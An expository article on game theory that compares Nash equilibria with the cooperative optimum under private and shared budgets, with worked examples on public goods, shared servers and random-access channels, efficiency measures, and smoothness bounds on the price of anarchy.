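# Nash equilibrium and the cooperative optimum in games with coupled payoffs and limited budgets

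## Games in which payoffs interact and budgets are limited

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' actions as well as its own. Such payoffs are called coupled. In many of these situations, the players also have limited budgets of power, money, water, bandwidth or effort. Examples include radio transmitters that interfere with one another, farmers who draw on one reservoir, and neighbours who decide how much to pay into a common fund.

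When each player in such a game does the best it can for itself, the joint result is usually worse than the best those players could achieve together with the same budgets. The shortfall may be a few per cent or nearly the whole value at stake. Measuring it requires a precise account of what players do when they act alone and a chosen measure of the joint result.

### Players, actions and equilibrium

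A game has $N$ players, each with a set of possible actions and a payoff function that assigns the player a number for every combination of all players' actions. Su and van der Schaar (2010), in *Structural Solutions For Additively Coupled Sum Constrained Games*, write the payoff of player $n$ as $u_n(a_n, a_{-n})$, where $a_n$ is the player's own action and $a_{-n}$ is the other players' actions. An action can be a single number, such as a sum of money to give away, or a list of numbers, such as the power a transmitter puts on each of several channels. The players choose independently and at the same time.

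Hold the others' actions fixed, and the action that maximises player $n$'s payoff is its best response. A Nash equilibrium, which the mathematician John Nash introduced in papers of 1950 and 1951, is a set of actions $a^*$ in which every player is already making a best response:

$$u_n(a_n^*, a_{-n}^*) \ge u_n(a_n, a_{-n}^*) \quad \text{for every player } n \text{ and every action } a_n \text{ open to it.}$$

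In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own action alone. The condition doesn't cover joint changes, so an equilibrium can exist even when all the players would gain if they changed their actions together.

Some games have no equilibrium unless the players may randomise. In matching pennies, for instance, one of the two players always wants to switch. Games with divisible budgets seldom have this problem. Su and van der Schaar rely on the standard result that an equilibrium exists if each player's action set is convex, closed and bounded, and each payoff is continuous in all the actions and quasi-concave (roughly, single-peaked) in the player's own action. The set of ways to divide a fixed budget is convex, closed and bounded. Players may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, remark that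 a bound on how bad equilibria are is much more compelling when there is reason to expect players to reach one.

### Private budgets and shared budgets

The word "budget" covers two different constraints, and the mathematics changes with the choice between them. A private budget limits what one player can spend in total, whatever the others do. In Su and van der Schaar's model each player spreads its spending over $K$ uses, subject to

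$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_n^k \le M_n .$$

Once a transmitter reaches its power limit $M_n$, it can raise its power in one frequency band only by lowering it in another. Other transmitters can reduce its payoff by interfering with its signal, but they cannot change $M_n$ or take any of its power.

A shared budget limits what all the players can use together. If player $n$ uses an amount $x_n$ of a network link with capacity $C$, the constraint is

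$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n \le C ,$$

and player $n$ can take at most $C$ minus whatever the others have taken. Its set of feasible actions is now a function of their actions. To make the dependence visible, *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) writes that set as $X_n(x_{-n})$ where an ordinary game would have a fixed $X_n$. An equilibrium of such a game is a generalised Nash equilibrium: a joint action that respects the shared constraint and from which no player gains by moving to another action that is feasible given what the others are doing.

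A small example from Facchinei and Kanzow (2007), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, brings out how much this changes. Two players share a budget of 1. Player 1 would like to use all of it and bears a cost of $(x_1 - 1)^2$; player 2 would like half and bears a cost of $(x_2 - \tfrac12)^2$. Neither cost depends on the other player's action, so with private budgets of 1 each they would simply take what they want and nobody would lose. Under the shared budget they want 1.5 units between them and have 1. Suppose player 1 holds 0.6 and player 2 holds 0.4. Both would like more, there is none left, and neither gains by taking less, so this is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to every split $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ with $\alpha$ between ½ and 1. There are infinitely many equilibria, and they are not equally good: the two costs add up to 1/8 when player 1 has 0.75 and to 1/4 at either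 end of the range. (One way of choosing among them, the variational equilibrium, requires all players to face the same shadow price, the gain from one more unit of the shared budget.)

Some theorists have denied that this is a game. Facchinei and Kanzow quote the economist Ichiishi, who objected in 1983 that each player must know the others' actions before it knows which of its own are feasible. He called the construction a pseudo-game, useful only for proving that equilibria exist. Debreu had introduced it for that purpose in 1952, as preparation for his and Arrow's 1954 proof that a market economy, in which prices determine what each consumer can afford, has an equilibrium.

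The objection is fair if players are literally supposed to choose simultaneously and the total then happens to fit. It has less force where something else keeps the total within the limit, and *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) lists the usual candidates: agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement such as regulation. A protocol can also enforce the limit. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a link that divides its capacity in proportion to the players' bids, so no combination of bids can exceed it. In some engineering uses, no players make the choices. Facchinei and Kanzow give the example of telephone wires that interfere inside a common cable, where a single operator computes the equilibrium power levels and imposes them because it considers them a good allocation.

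### Welfare, efficiency and the two prices

Welfare is a single number that rates a joint action for the whole group. The usual choice is the sum of payoffs,

$$W(a) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n(a),$$

and the cooperative optimum is the feasible joint action for which it is highest. The name describes what the players could achieve if they chose jointly, and leaves open whether they would agree to do so.

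Pareto optimality is a weaker standard than the cooperative optimum and doesn't require summing the players' payoffs. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Every cooperative optimum is Pareto optimal, since a change that helped someone and hurt nobody would raise the sum. But not every Pareto optimal outcome is a cooperative optimum, because a game can have many Pareto optimal outcomes with quite different sums.

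The efficiency of an equilibrium is its welfare divided by the welfare of the cooperative optimum. It lies between 0 and 1 if welfare is never negative and the optimum is above zero. In games where players bear costs, efficiency is instead the optimal cost divided by the equilibrium cost, which has the same range. When a game has several equilibria, the efficiency of the worst is the price of anarchy and the efficiency of the best is the price of stability. In Facchinei and Kanzow's example, the price of anarchy is ½ and the price of stability is 1, because the best equilibrium, with player 1 at 0.75, is also the cooperative optimum.

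The price of stability and the price of anarchy can be much further apart. Roughgarden and Tardos take $k$ travellers who share a start and a destination and can use either of two links. One link costs $k$ in total, the other slightly more than 1, and the users of a link split its cost equally. Everyone using the cheaper link is both an equilibrium and the optimum. Everyone using the expensive link is also an equilibrium, because each pays 1 and a traveller who switched alone would pay slightly more. With ten travellers, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is about 0.1. The price of stability is the relevant figure if a designer can propose an outcome and the players then only decide whether to stick to it, since the best equilibrium is the natural one to propose. A guarantee that has to hold without a designer must use the price of anarchy, which is based on the worst equilibrium.

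Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the worst-case ratio in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", and Papadimitriou coined "price of anarchy" in 2001. Papers differ on which quantity goes in the numerator. Roughgarden and Tardos use the equilibrium. Many other papers, including *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023), use the optimum, so both prices are at least 1 and a higher number means lower efficiency. In such a paper, a price of anarchy of 4 corresponds to an efficiency of 0.25. Researchers also use "price of anarchy" for the worst efficiency over a whole class of games, which is a bound that holds for every game in the class.

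### The linear public good

The linear public good is about the simplest game with private budgets and coupled payoffs, and every quantity in it has a one-line formula. Each of $N$ players has a budget of 1 and gives an amount $g_n$ between 0 and 1 to a common project. Every player, giver or not, then receives $m$ times the total given:

$$u_n = (1 - g_n) + m \sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j , \qquad \frac{1}{N} < m < 1 .$$

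If player $n$ gives one more unit, it loses 1 and gets back $m$, a net change of $m - 1$, which is negative whatever the others do. Each player's best response is therefore always to give nothing, so the only equilibrium is the one in which nobody gives. Each player then keeps its budget, and total welfare is $N$.

For the group, the same unit costs 1 and returns $m$ to each of $N$ players, a net change of $mN - 1$, which is positive. Writing $G$ for the total given, welfare is $N + (mN - 1)G$. It rises with every unit, so at the cooperative optimum everyone gives everything, each player receives $mN$, and total welfare is $mN^2$. Dividing the one by the other,

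$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{N}{mN^2} = \frac{1}{mN}.$$

Since there is only one equilibrium, this is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability. The whole gap comes from the $m(N-1)$ that each unit of giving is worth to the other players and that the giver leaves out of its calculation. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. With $m = 0.5$:

| Players | Payoff each at equilibrium | Payoff each at optimum | Total at equilibrium | Total at optimum | Efficiency |
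|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.1 |

The four-player case also shows that an outcome can be Pareto optimal without being the cooperative optimum. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the givers get 1.5 each and the fourth gets 2.5. The total of 7 is below the optimal 8, but the outcome is Pareto optimal because any other choice of gifts leaves the fourth player with less than 2.5. The equilibrium, in which everybody gets 1, is not Pareto optimal because all four players would prefer the cooperative optimum.

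Whether adding players lowers efficiency depends on what stays fixed as the group grows. With $m$ fixed, a newcomer benefits from the project without reducing anyone else's benefit, as with street lighting, and efficiency falls as $1/N$. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) instead have an organiser multiply the contributions by a factor $c$ and split the proceeds evenly, so $m = c/N$ shrinks as players join. Their price of anarchy, with the optimum in the numerator, is $c$, so efficiency is $1/c$ for any $N \ge c$. The net loss from giving a unit, $1 - c/N$, grows with $N$, so the incentive to keep one's money gets stronger even though efficiency stays the same.

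Efficiency is also a poor guide to temptation because it is lowest just before $m$ reaches 1, when players gain almost nothing by not giving. With 20 players and $m = 0.99$, a player who gives a unit loses a net 0.01, and efficiency is about 0.05. At $m = 1.01$, everyone gives everything and efficiency is 1.

The equilibrium is so extreme because the payoffs are linear. The model in *Decisions of Public Goods Game Through the lens of Game Theory* (2025) gives player $n$ an income $M_n$ and a payoff $U_n(M_n - g_n, G)$ that need not be linear in either argument. A player who gives some but not all of its income stops where the last unit is worth as much to it in private use as in the public good. At the welfare optimum, the last unit is worth as much in private use as it is to all the players combined in the public good. Players then give something at equilibrium, but less than the welfare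 optimum requires.

*The Networked Common Goods Game* (2010) shows that diminishing returns alone do not prevent inefficient equilibria. Each of $N$ players splits one unit between a private good and a common good that already holds one unit, and gets a payoff of $x^{1-\epsilon}$ from each, where $x$ is the total amount in that good. If everyone keeps everything private, both of a player's goods hold one unit, so no player gains by shifting. This is an equilibrium in which each player gets 2. If everyone gave everything to the common good, each would get $(N+1)^{1-\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 99 players, that is 10, so the equilibrium's efficiency is at most 0.2, and it falls towards zero as $N$ grows.

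### What the sum of payoffs takes for granted

Adding payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to every player. This assumption is often defensible when payoffs are money, data rates or minutes of delay. Roughgarden and Tardos recommend the qualitative Pareto comparison when payoffs are abstract numbers that only express a player's preferences.

The difficulty is more than a matter of taste, because equilibrium theory does not fix the units of payoff. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard account of choice under risk, multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves that player's preferences unchanged. Best responses and equilibria therefore stay the same, but efficiency can change. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 at the equilibrium, where both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves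 the other with 1. Efficiency, measured as the equilibrium total divided by the highest total, is 4/6, or 0.67. If player 1's payoffs are tripled, the equilibrium total becomes 6 + 2 = 8. The highest total is now 12 + 1 = 13, reached when player 1 defects alone, compared with 9 + 3 = 12 under mutual cooperation, so efficiency drops to 8/13, or 0.62. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) makes the same point using the reciprocals of these ratios.

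They fix this by multiplying payoffs instead of adding them. The product, known as Nash welfare, gives an efficiency of 4/9 in this game both before and after the tripling, because the factor of 3 cancels from the numerator and denominator. But the product compounds with the number of players, so an efficiency of 0.1 per player becomes $10^{-20}$ in a 20-player game. Taking the $N$th root turns the product into a geometric mean, which is on a scale comparable with the sum.

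The zero point of the payoffs matters as much as their unit. Apt and Schäfer note that both prices change if a constant is added to everyone's payoff. If each player in the four-player public good receives an unrelated income of 10, the decision they face is the same, but welfare becomes 44 at equilibrium and 48 at the optimum, so efficiency rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If only gains over the initial budget count, efficiency is 0. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, prove more generally that when players' units are comparable but their zero points are arbitrary, only ratios of differences are meaningful, such as "this change gains three times as much as that one". A figure like 0.5 is therefore meaningful only if the report defines a payoff of zero. In the public good, zero means having neither money nor the project.

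Besides the sum and the product, *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (2026) defines egalitarian welfare, the payoff of the worst-off player. In the public good game, efficiency is $1/(mN)$ whether measured by the sum, the geometric mean or the worst-off payoff, because the players' payoffs are equal to one another at both the equilibrium and the optimum. In other games the measures can differ widely. Roughgarden and Tardos consider $N$ jobs that each pick one of $N$ identical machines, where a job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine. In one equilibrium every job chooses at random, since all machines then have the same expected load. Each job's expected cost is $2 - 1/N$, against 1 at the optimum, so efficiency measured by the sum of costs never falls below ½. Efficiency measured by the load on the most crowded machine falls to zero as $N$ grows, because the expected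 value of that load is of the order of $\log N / \log\log N$, against 1 at the optimum.

According to the 2025 paper, the right measure depends on which comparisons between players one is prepared to defend. If the players' payoffs share a common unit, the measure is their sum, possibly weighted. If one can tell only who is worse off, and not by how much, it is the payoff of the worst-off player. If neither units nor zero points are comparable, it is the product of the players' gains over some benchmark outcome.

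The same paper applies the last case to irrigation, where the shared budget is a fixed volume of water. Farmer $n$ gains $q_n$ per unit of water, and no regulator can verify the $q_n$. Maximising the product of the farmers' gains, each raised to the power of that farmer's water right, divides the water in proportion to the rights, whatever the values of $q_n$. Maximising the sum of the gains would give all the water to the farmer with the highest $q_n$. If two farmers hold equal rights and gain 1 and 2 per unit, an equal split maximises the product but has an efficiency of 0.75 when measured by the sum.

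## An exact calculation of the gap for users of one server

The gap in the linear public good arises because each giver ignores an externality. Ignored externalities also separate the equilibrium from the optimum in any game with smooth payoffs. In some of these games, a few lines of algebra give the size of the loss.

### The missing term

Take a player $n$ who divides a private budget $M_n$ among $K$ uses. To maximise its own payoff, it shifts spending between uses until the last unit earns the same in each. That common return is the shadow price of its budget, $\lambda_n$. In the model of Su and van der Schaar, every use that player $n$ spends something on (and has not filled to a cap) therefore satisfies, at equilibrium,

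$$\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial a_n^k} = \lambda_n .$$

Maximising the sum of payoffs under the same budgets gives instead

$$\frac{\partial u_n}{\partial a_n^k} + \sum_{m \ne n} \frac{\partial u_m}{\partial a_n^k} = \lambda_n ,$$

usually with a different value of $\lambda_n$. The added sum is the externality of one more unit in use $k$. If it is negative, as with radio interference, the last unit is worth less to the group than to the player, and the player over-uses. If it is positive, as with gifts to a common project, the player under-uses.

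If a player spends its whole budget at both the equilibrium and the cooperative optimum, its selfish choice can be wrong only in how it divides the budget. Differences in externality between uses distort that division. Suppose a player splits a budget of 1 between uses A and B and gets $2\sqrt{a}$ from an amount $a$ in either. Acting alone, it puts half in each. If each unit in A reduces a neighbour's payoff by 0.5 and spending in B doesn't affect the neighbour, the split that maximizes their combined payoff puts about 0.34 in A. If each unit in B also reduces the neighbour's payoff by 0.5, the best split is half and half, so the player's selfish choice is optimal.

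Both conditions compare slopes at a single point, so they guarantee only that a small move from the equilibrium in the direction of the missing term raises welfare. Even in a game with negative externalities, a player may use more at the optimum than at the equilibrium, as one of the three users does in an example below.

A shared budget can also make an equilibrium inefficient, even without any externality in the payoffs, as in the example of two players who want 1.5 units between them but have only 1. According to *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019), each player may face its own shadow price at a generalised Nash equilibrium, whereas one shadow price applies to everybody at the optimum.

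If each player also counted the others' payoffs, its decision would take the missing term into account. *Optimal Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory* (2007) shows that, for transmitters with power budgets, Pareto-optimal outcomes are equilibria of a modified game in which each player's payoff also includes the others' payoffs multiplied by positive weights. Charging each player for the externality it causes works in a similar way.

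### Dubey's theorem

It would be surprising if the missing term happened to be harmless at an equilibrium, and Dubey (1983), in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria*, made this precise. His players each choose a list of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1, which is a private budget. Their payoffs are twice continuously differentiable. For almost all such games, he proved three things:

- The game has finitely many equilibria.
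- If an equilibrium is Pareto optimal, at least one player is at a vertex of its action set, which here means that it spends nothing or puts its whole budget into one use.
- If an equilibrium is strong, meaning that no group of players can change its actions jointly so that some members gain and none lose, at most one player is away from a vertex.

"Almost all" means an open and dense set of games. An arbitrarily small change in payoffs can bring any other game into the set, and a game in the set stays there under any small enough change.

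The proof works by counting equations. Suppose the players together choose $r$ numbers and no budget limit binds. At an equilibrium, each player's payoff has zero slope in each of that player's own numbers. This gives $r$ equations in $r$ unknowns, which typically have isolated solutions. For an equilibrium to be Pareto optimal, some weighted sum of the payoffs must also have zero slope in every direction, with weights that are non-negative and not all zero. This adds at least one more equation, and $r+1$ equations in $r$ unknowns typically have no solution, so an equilibrium is typically not Pareto optimal.

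In the paper's example, player 1 chooses $x_1$ and player 2 chooses $x_2$, both between 0 and 1, and each wants to minimize the squared distance from $(x_1, x_2)$ to its own ideal point. Let player 1's ideal be (0.2, 0.4) and player 2's be (0.6, 0.8). Each player sets the coordinate it controls to its own ideal value, so the equilibrium is (0.2, 0.8), where both squared distances are 0.16. The Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the straight line between the two ideals, and at its midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), both squared distances are 0.08. The equilibrium is off this line whenever the ideals differ in both coordinates, however slightly. If both ideals lie beyond the corner (1, 1), however, both players choose 1, and this equilibrium is Pareto optimal and remains so when the ideals shift a little.

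Kulkarni summarises the theorem as the generic inefficiency of Nash equilibria but leaves out the exception for vertices. The exception matters when budgets are limited, because players often do best by spending nothing or by putting their whole budget in one place. An equilibrium at a vertex can still be inefficient, as in the linear public good game, where every player gives nothing.

*Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* extends the result to trade. With finitely many traders and a smooth rule that turns their actions into trades, equilibria tend to be inefficient for generic preferences. These results don't give the size of the loss. At a generic equilibrium, it could be one millionth of the optimum or nearly all of it, and calculating it requires solving the game.

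### Users of one server

Su and van der Schaar (2009), in *Linearly Coupled Communication Games*, study a family of games simple enough to solve completely. $N$ users send packets at random times to one server, which can process $\mu$ packets per second on average. User $n$ chooses its sending rate $a_n$. Packets wait in a queue, and the average delay is one divided by the spare capacity, $\mu - \sum_m a_m$. Each user wants a high rate and a short delay, and its payoff is the ratio of the two, with an exponent $\beta_n > 0$ for how much it cares about the rate. A slightly more general version lets a unit of user $m$'s action take up $\tau_m$ units of capacity:

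$$u_n = a_n^{\beta_n}\Big(\mu - \sum_{m=1}^{N} \tau_m a_m\Big).$$

The capacity $\mu$ works like a shared budget that the users never exhaust, since every payoff falls to zero as the total load reaches $\mu$. The formula assumes that all users have the same average delay. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker analyses selfish users of a similar server and stresses that the outcome depends on the order in which the server handles packets.

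To find the equilibrium, write $S$ for the spare capacity $\mu - \sum_m \tau_m a_m$ and take logarithms, which leaves each user's best choice unchanged. User $n$ maximises $\beta_n \log a_n + \log S$. Setting the slope in $a_n$ to zero gives $\beta_n / a_n = \tau_n / S$, or

$$\tau_n a_n = \beta_n S .$$

Each user's load is $\beta_n$ times the spare capacity. The loads and the spare capacity add up to $\mu$, so $S = \mu/(1 + \sum_m \beta_m)$ and

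$$a_n^{NE} = \frac{\beta_n\, \mu}{\tau_n\big(1 + \sum_{m} \beta_m\big)} .$$

For the Pareto-optimal outcomes, Su and van der Schaar maximise a weighted sum of log payoffs, $\sum_n \omega_n \log u_n$, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted sum of the payoffs themselves could miss some of these outcomes, because the set of achievable payoffs need not be convex. In logarithms it is convex, and varying the weights traces out the whole Pareto boundary. The slope condition is now $\tau_n a_n = \omega_n \beta_n S$, which gives

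$$a_n^{PB} = \frac{\omega_n \beta_n\, \mu}{\tau_n\big(1 + \sum_{m} \omega_m \beta_m\big)} .$$

Replacing every $\omega_n$ with 1 turns this into the equilibrium formula, so each user acts as though its own weight were 1. The weights must add up to 1, so they cannot all equal 1 when there are two or more users, and the equilibrium is then always Pareto inefficient.

### How large the loss is

Su and van der Schaar measure the loss against a chosen point on the Pareto boundary by the weighted log ratio

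$$L = \sum_{n} \omega_n \log \frac{u_n^{NE}}{u_n^{PB}} .$$

Its exponential, $e^L$, is a weighted geometric mean of the users' payoff ratios, so it is an efficiency on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Let $x_n$ be user $n$'s equilibrium action divided by its Pareto-optimal one, let $x_0$ be the same ratio for spare capacity, and let $D = 1 + \sum_n \omega_n\beta_n$. Then $L/D$ is the logarithm of the geometric mean of $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_N$, with weights proportional to 1 for $x_0$ and $\omega_n\beta_n$ for each $x_n$. The arithmetic mean with the same weights is exactly 1, because loads and spare capacity add up to $\mu$ in both outcomes. A geometric mean lies between the harmonic mean and the arithmetic mean, and so

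$$D \,\log \frac{D^2}{\big(1 + \sum_n \omega_n^2 \beta_n\big)\big(1 + \sum_n \beta_n\big)} \;<\; L \;<\; 0 .$$

Their numerical example has three users with $\beta = (1.5, 1, 0.5)$, $\tau = (3, 4, 5)$, a capacity of 10 and equal weights.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action at equilibrium | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| Payoff at equilibrium | 3.49 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Action at the Pareto-optimal point | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
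| Payoff at the Pareto-optimal point | 3.80 | 2.08 | 2.04 |

All three users cut their actions by a third and gain, user 1 by 9 per cent and user 3 by 63 per cent. $L$ is $-0.288$, which is an efficiency of 0.75. The lower bound on $L$ is $-0.575$, which is an efficiency of 0.56. The bounds are loose, but they rule out a collapse in efficiency in this game.

The sum of payoffs would be a poor measure here. The payoffs have different exponents and are therefore in different units, and the sum is highest, at about 11.6, when user 1's action rises to about 1.94 and user 2 is excluded. User 1 uses more at this optimum than at the equilibrium, even though it imposes a negative externality throughout.

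The sum is easier to defend when the users are identical. Set every $\beta$ and $\tau$ to 1. Each user then sends $\mu/(N+1)$ at equilibrium, and the spare capacity is also $\mu/(N+1)$, so each payoff is $\mu^2/(N+1)^2$. No other equilibrium exists, which makes the price of anarchy and the price of stability equal. Total welfare for a total load $A$ is $A(\mu - A)$, however the users divide the load, and it is highest at $A = \mu/2$. With an even division, each sends $\mu/(2N)$ and gets $\mu^2/(4N)$. Hence

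$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\mu^2/(N+1)^2}{\mu^2/(4N)} = \frac{4N}{(N+1)^2} .$$

| Users | Share of capacity used at equilibrium | Share used at optimum | Efficiency | Lower bound on efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The lower bound in this case is the square of the true efficiency. For any fixed number of users, this bound is positive and so is every user's payoff. But no positive bound holds for all $N$, because efficiency falls towards zero roughly as $4/N$. If all users have the same $\beta \le 1$, which measures how much they care about their rate, efficiency still falls in proportion to $1/N$, with a different constant. At $\beta = 0.5$, ten users have an efficiency of 0.40.

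With ten users, the equilibrium moves 1.8 times as many packets as the optimum and makes each wait 5.5 times as long. The difference arises because the equilibrium condition leaves out the term for the other users' losses. At the optimum, a user that raised its rate slightly would gain $0.45\mu$ per unit of increase, and the other nine together would lose the same amount. If the others kept to their optimal rates, the user's best response would be to raise its own rate from $0.05\mu$ to $0.275\mu$. This would triple its payoff and reduce each of the others' payoffs by 45 per cent.

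If one user cuts its rate by 1 per cent from the equilibrium, it loses about 0.01 per cent of its payoff, because its equilibrium rate was the best response to the others' rates. If all ten users make the same cut, each gains about 9 per cent. The users need some way to coordinate, although Su and van der Schaar show that suitable beliefs about one another's reactions can bring them to the Pareto boundary without any messages.

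### Transmitters on one channel

In the server game, a user that sends more also lengthens its own delay, which eventually gives it a reason to stop. Random access to a radio channel lacks that brake. Time runs in slots, and in each slot user $n$ transmits a packet with probability $p_n$. The packet gets through only if nobody else transmits, so the user's throughput is

$$u_n = p_n \prod_{m \ne n} (1 - p_m) .$$

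Raising $p_n$ lowers every other user's chance of success but doesn't change user $n$'s own chance per packet. The only limit on user $n$ is $p_n \le 1$.

Park and van der Schaar (2008), in *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks*, prove that a set of transmission probabilities is an equilibrium exactly when at least one user always transmits. *Pricing and Intervention in Slotted-Aloha* (2012) reaches the same result by considering two cases. If every other user sometimes stays silent, user $n$'s throughput rises with $p_n$, so its best response is to transmit always. If some other user always transmits, user $n$ gets no throughput whatever it does, so every choice is a best response.

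When two or more users always transmit, the result is an equilibrium in which every packet collides and every payoff is zero. Another equilibrium has user 1 always transmitting and the others never transmitting, since a silent user would gain nothing by transmitting. User 1 then gets a packet through in every slot. This maximises the sum of payoffs, because that sum is the probability that exactly one user transmits and cannot exceed 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 0 and the price of stability is 1. Every efficiency between 0 and 1 also occurs, in equilibria where user 1 always transmits and the others sometimes cause collisions by transmitting too.

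Park and van der Schaar expect the collapse because always transmitting is never worse than any alternative, and a user can choose it without knowing anything about the others. Su and van der Schaar (2009), in *Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning*, call the result a tragedy of the commons. The collapse is the natural prediction when transmitting carries no penalty, as the model assumes. The efficient equilibrium depends on users staying silent when they have no reason to.

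A small cost per transmission, such as energy, changes the set of equilibria but hardly improves the worst one. With two users and a cost of 0.1 per packet sent, a user that faces certain collision prefers silence, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to transmit always. Three equilibria remain, a finite number, as Dubey's theorem leads one to expect. In two of them, one user has the channel to itself and the other now strictly prefers to stay silent. In the third, both transmit with probability 0.9. Each then succeeds in 9 per cent of slots, but its transmission costs equal the value of that throughput, so its net payoff is zero. The price of anarchy is still 0.

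A price of stability of 1 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the equilibrium behind it gives one user everything. Park and van der Schaar observe that the equilibria of this game are either inefficient or unfair. If welfare is the product of payoffs, or the payoff of the worst-off user, every equilibrium scores zero and the price of stability is 0 as well. Both of these measures favour $p_n = 1/N$ for everyone, at which the users together succeed in a fraction $(1 - 1/N)^{N-1}$ of slots. That is one half for two users and about 0.37 for a large number. For two users and free transmission, the outcomes compare as follows:

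| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Worst-off user | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always transmit | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| User 1 transmits alone | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Each transmits half the time at random | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| They take turns | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Not available in the game |

Taking turns is both fair and efficient, but it requires the users to coordinate their slots, and in this game each user can only fix one probability for the whole session. Treating the two users equally therefore halves the total throughput. The server game with identical users and $\beta = 1$ has no conflict between fairness and efficiency, because total welfare depends only on the total load and dividing that load evenly does not reduce it.

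## Bounds that hold for whole classes of games

The server and channel games have payoffs simple enough that the games can be solved by hand, but in most games nobody can write down the equilibria. Researchers can still bound the efficiency of these equilibria without finding them, because a proof can use the fact that no player at equilibrium gains by changing its action. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), ten years of such proofs about routing, facility location, scheduling and auctions had much the same structure. Roughgarden's *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015) states this structure as a general condition called smoothness.

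### The smoothness argument

Let $a$ be an equilibrium and $a^*$ the cooperative optimum. Each player could drop its equilibrium action and play its own part of the optimum, $a_n^*$, while the others stay where they are. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if there are constants $\lambda > 0$ and $\mu \ge 0$ such that

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n(a_n^*, a_{-n}) \;\ge\; \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a)$$

for every joint action $a$, whether or not it is an equilibrium. (Here $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are plain numbers, not a shadow price and a server's capacity.) The left-hand side adds up the results of $N$ separate moves, each made by one player alone. The condition limits how badly the others' current actions can spoil a player's part of the optimum.

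If $a$ is an equilibrium, then

$$W(a) \;\ge\; \sum_n u_n(a) \;\ge\; \sum_n u_n(a_n^*, a_{-n}) \;\ge\; \lambda W(a^*) - \mu W(a).$$

The first step is an equality when welfare is the sum of payoffs. The inequality also allows for welfare that goes to someone outside the game, such as an auctioneer's revenue. The second step is the equilibrium condition, applied once to each player, and the third is smoothness. Adding $\mu W(a)$ to both ends gives $(1+\mu)W(a) \ge \lambda W(a^*)$, and so

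$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{W(a)}{W(a^*)} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

This holds for every equilibrium, so it bounds the price of anarchy. If the same two constants work for every game in a class, the bound holds for the class.

In the linear public good game, the efficiency bound depends on the choice of constants. A player who switches to giving everything gets $m$ from its own gift and $m$ from each unit that the others give. Summed over all $N$ players, the left-hand side of the condition is $mN + m(N-1)G$, where $G$ is the total currently given. The condition holds for any $\mu \ge 0$ if $\lambda = (m+\mu)/(mN)$. With four players and $m = 0.5$, the lower bound on efficiency is 0.25 for $\mu = 0$, 0.375 for $\mu = 1$ and 0.475 for $\mu = 9$. As $\mu$ grows, the bound approaches the exact efficiency of 0.5.

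Smoothness bounds aren't always that close to the true worst case. When players choose among parallel links whose delay rises linearly with traffic, the worst equilibrium in which no player randomises has an efficiency of 3/4. Roughgarden points out that no smoothness argument can prove this figure, because a smoothness bound would also cover equilibria in which players randomise, and some of those are less efficient. Smoothness bounds can also be loose when a designer has altered the players' payoffs, which is the case *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) studies.

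### Players who never reach an equilibrium

The smoothness condition covers every joint action $a$, so the proof uses only one property of the equilibrium, that players do not regret, on average, having passed up $a_n^*$.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions from which no player gains, in expectation, by committing in advance to one fixed action. The players' actions may be correlated, as if a mediator drew a joint action and told each player its part. Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six resources numbered 0 to 5, where a player's cost is the number of users on its resource. The mediator randomises over all arrangements that use only the even or only the odd resources, with two players on one of the three and one player on each of the other two. Each player's expected cost is 1.5. A player that commits to any fixed resource also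 has an expected cost of 1.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who knew its assigned resource could reduce its expected cost to 1 by moving to the next one, which is empty. At the optimum each player's cost is 1, so efficiency is 0.67.

The bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria if we take expectations in the chain of inequalities. The second step holds because, by definition, no player in a coarse correlated equilibrium can raise its expected payoff by always playing $a_n^*$ instead. The other steps hold for every joint action, so they also hold in expectation.

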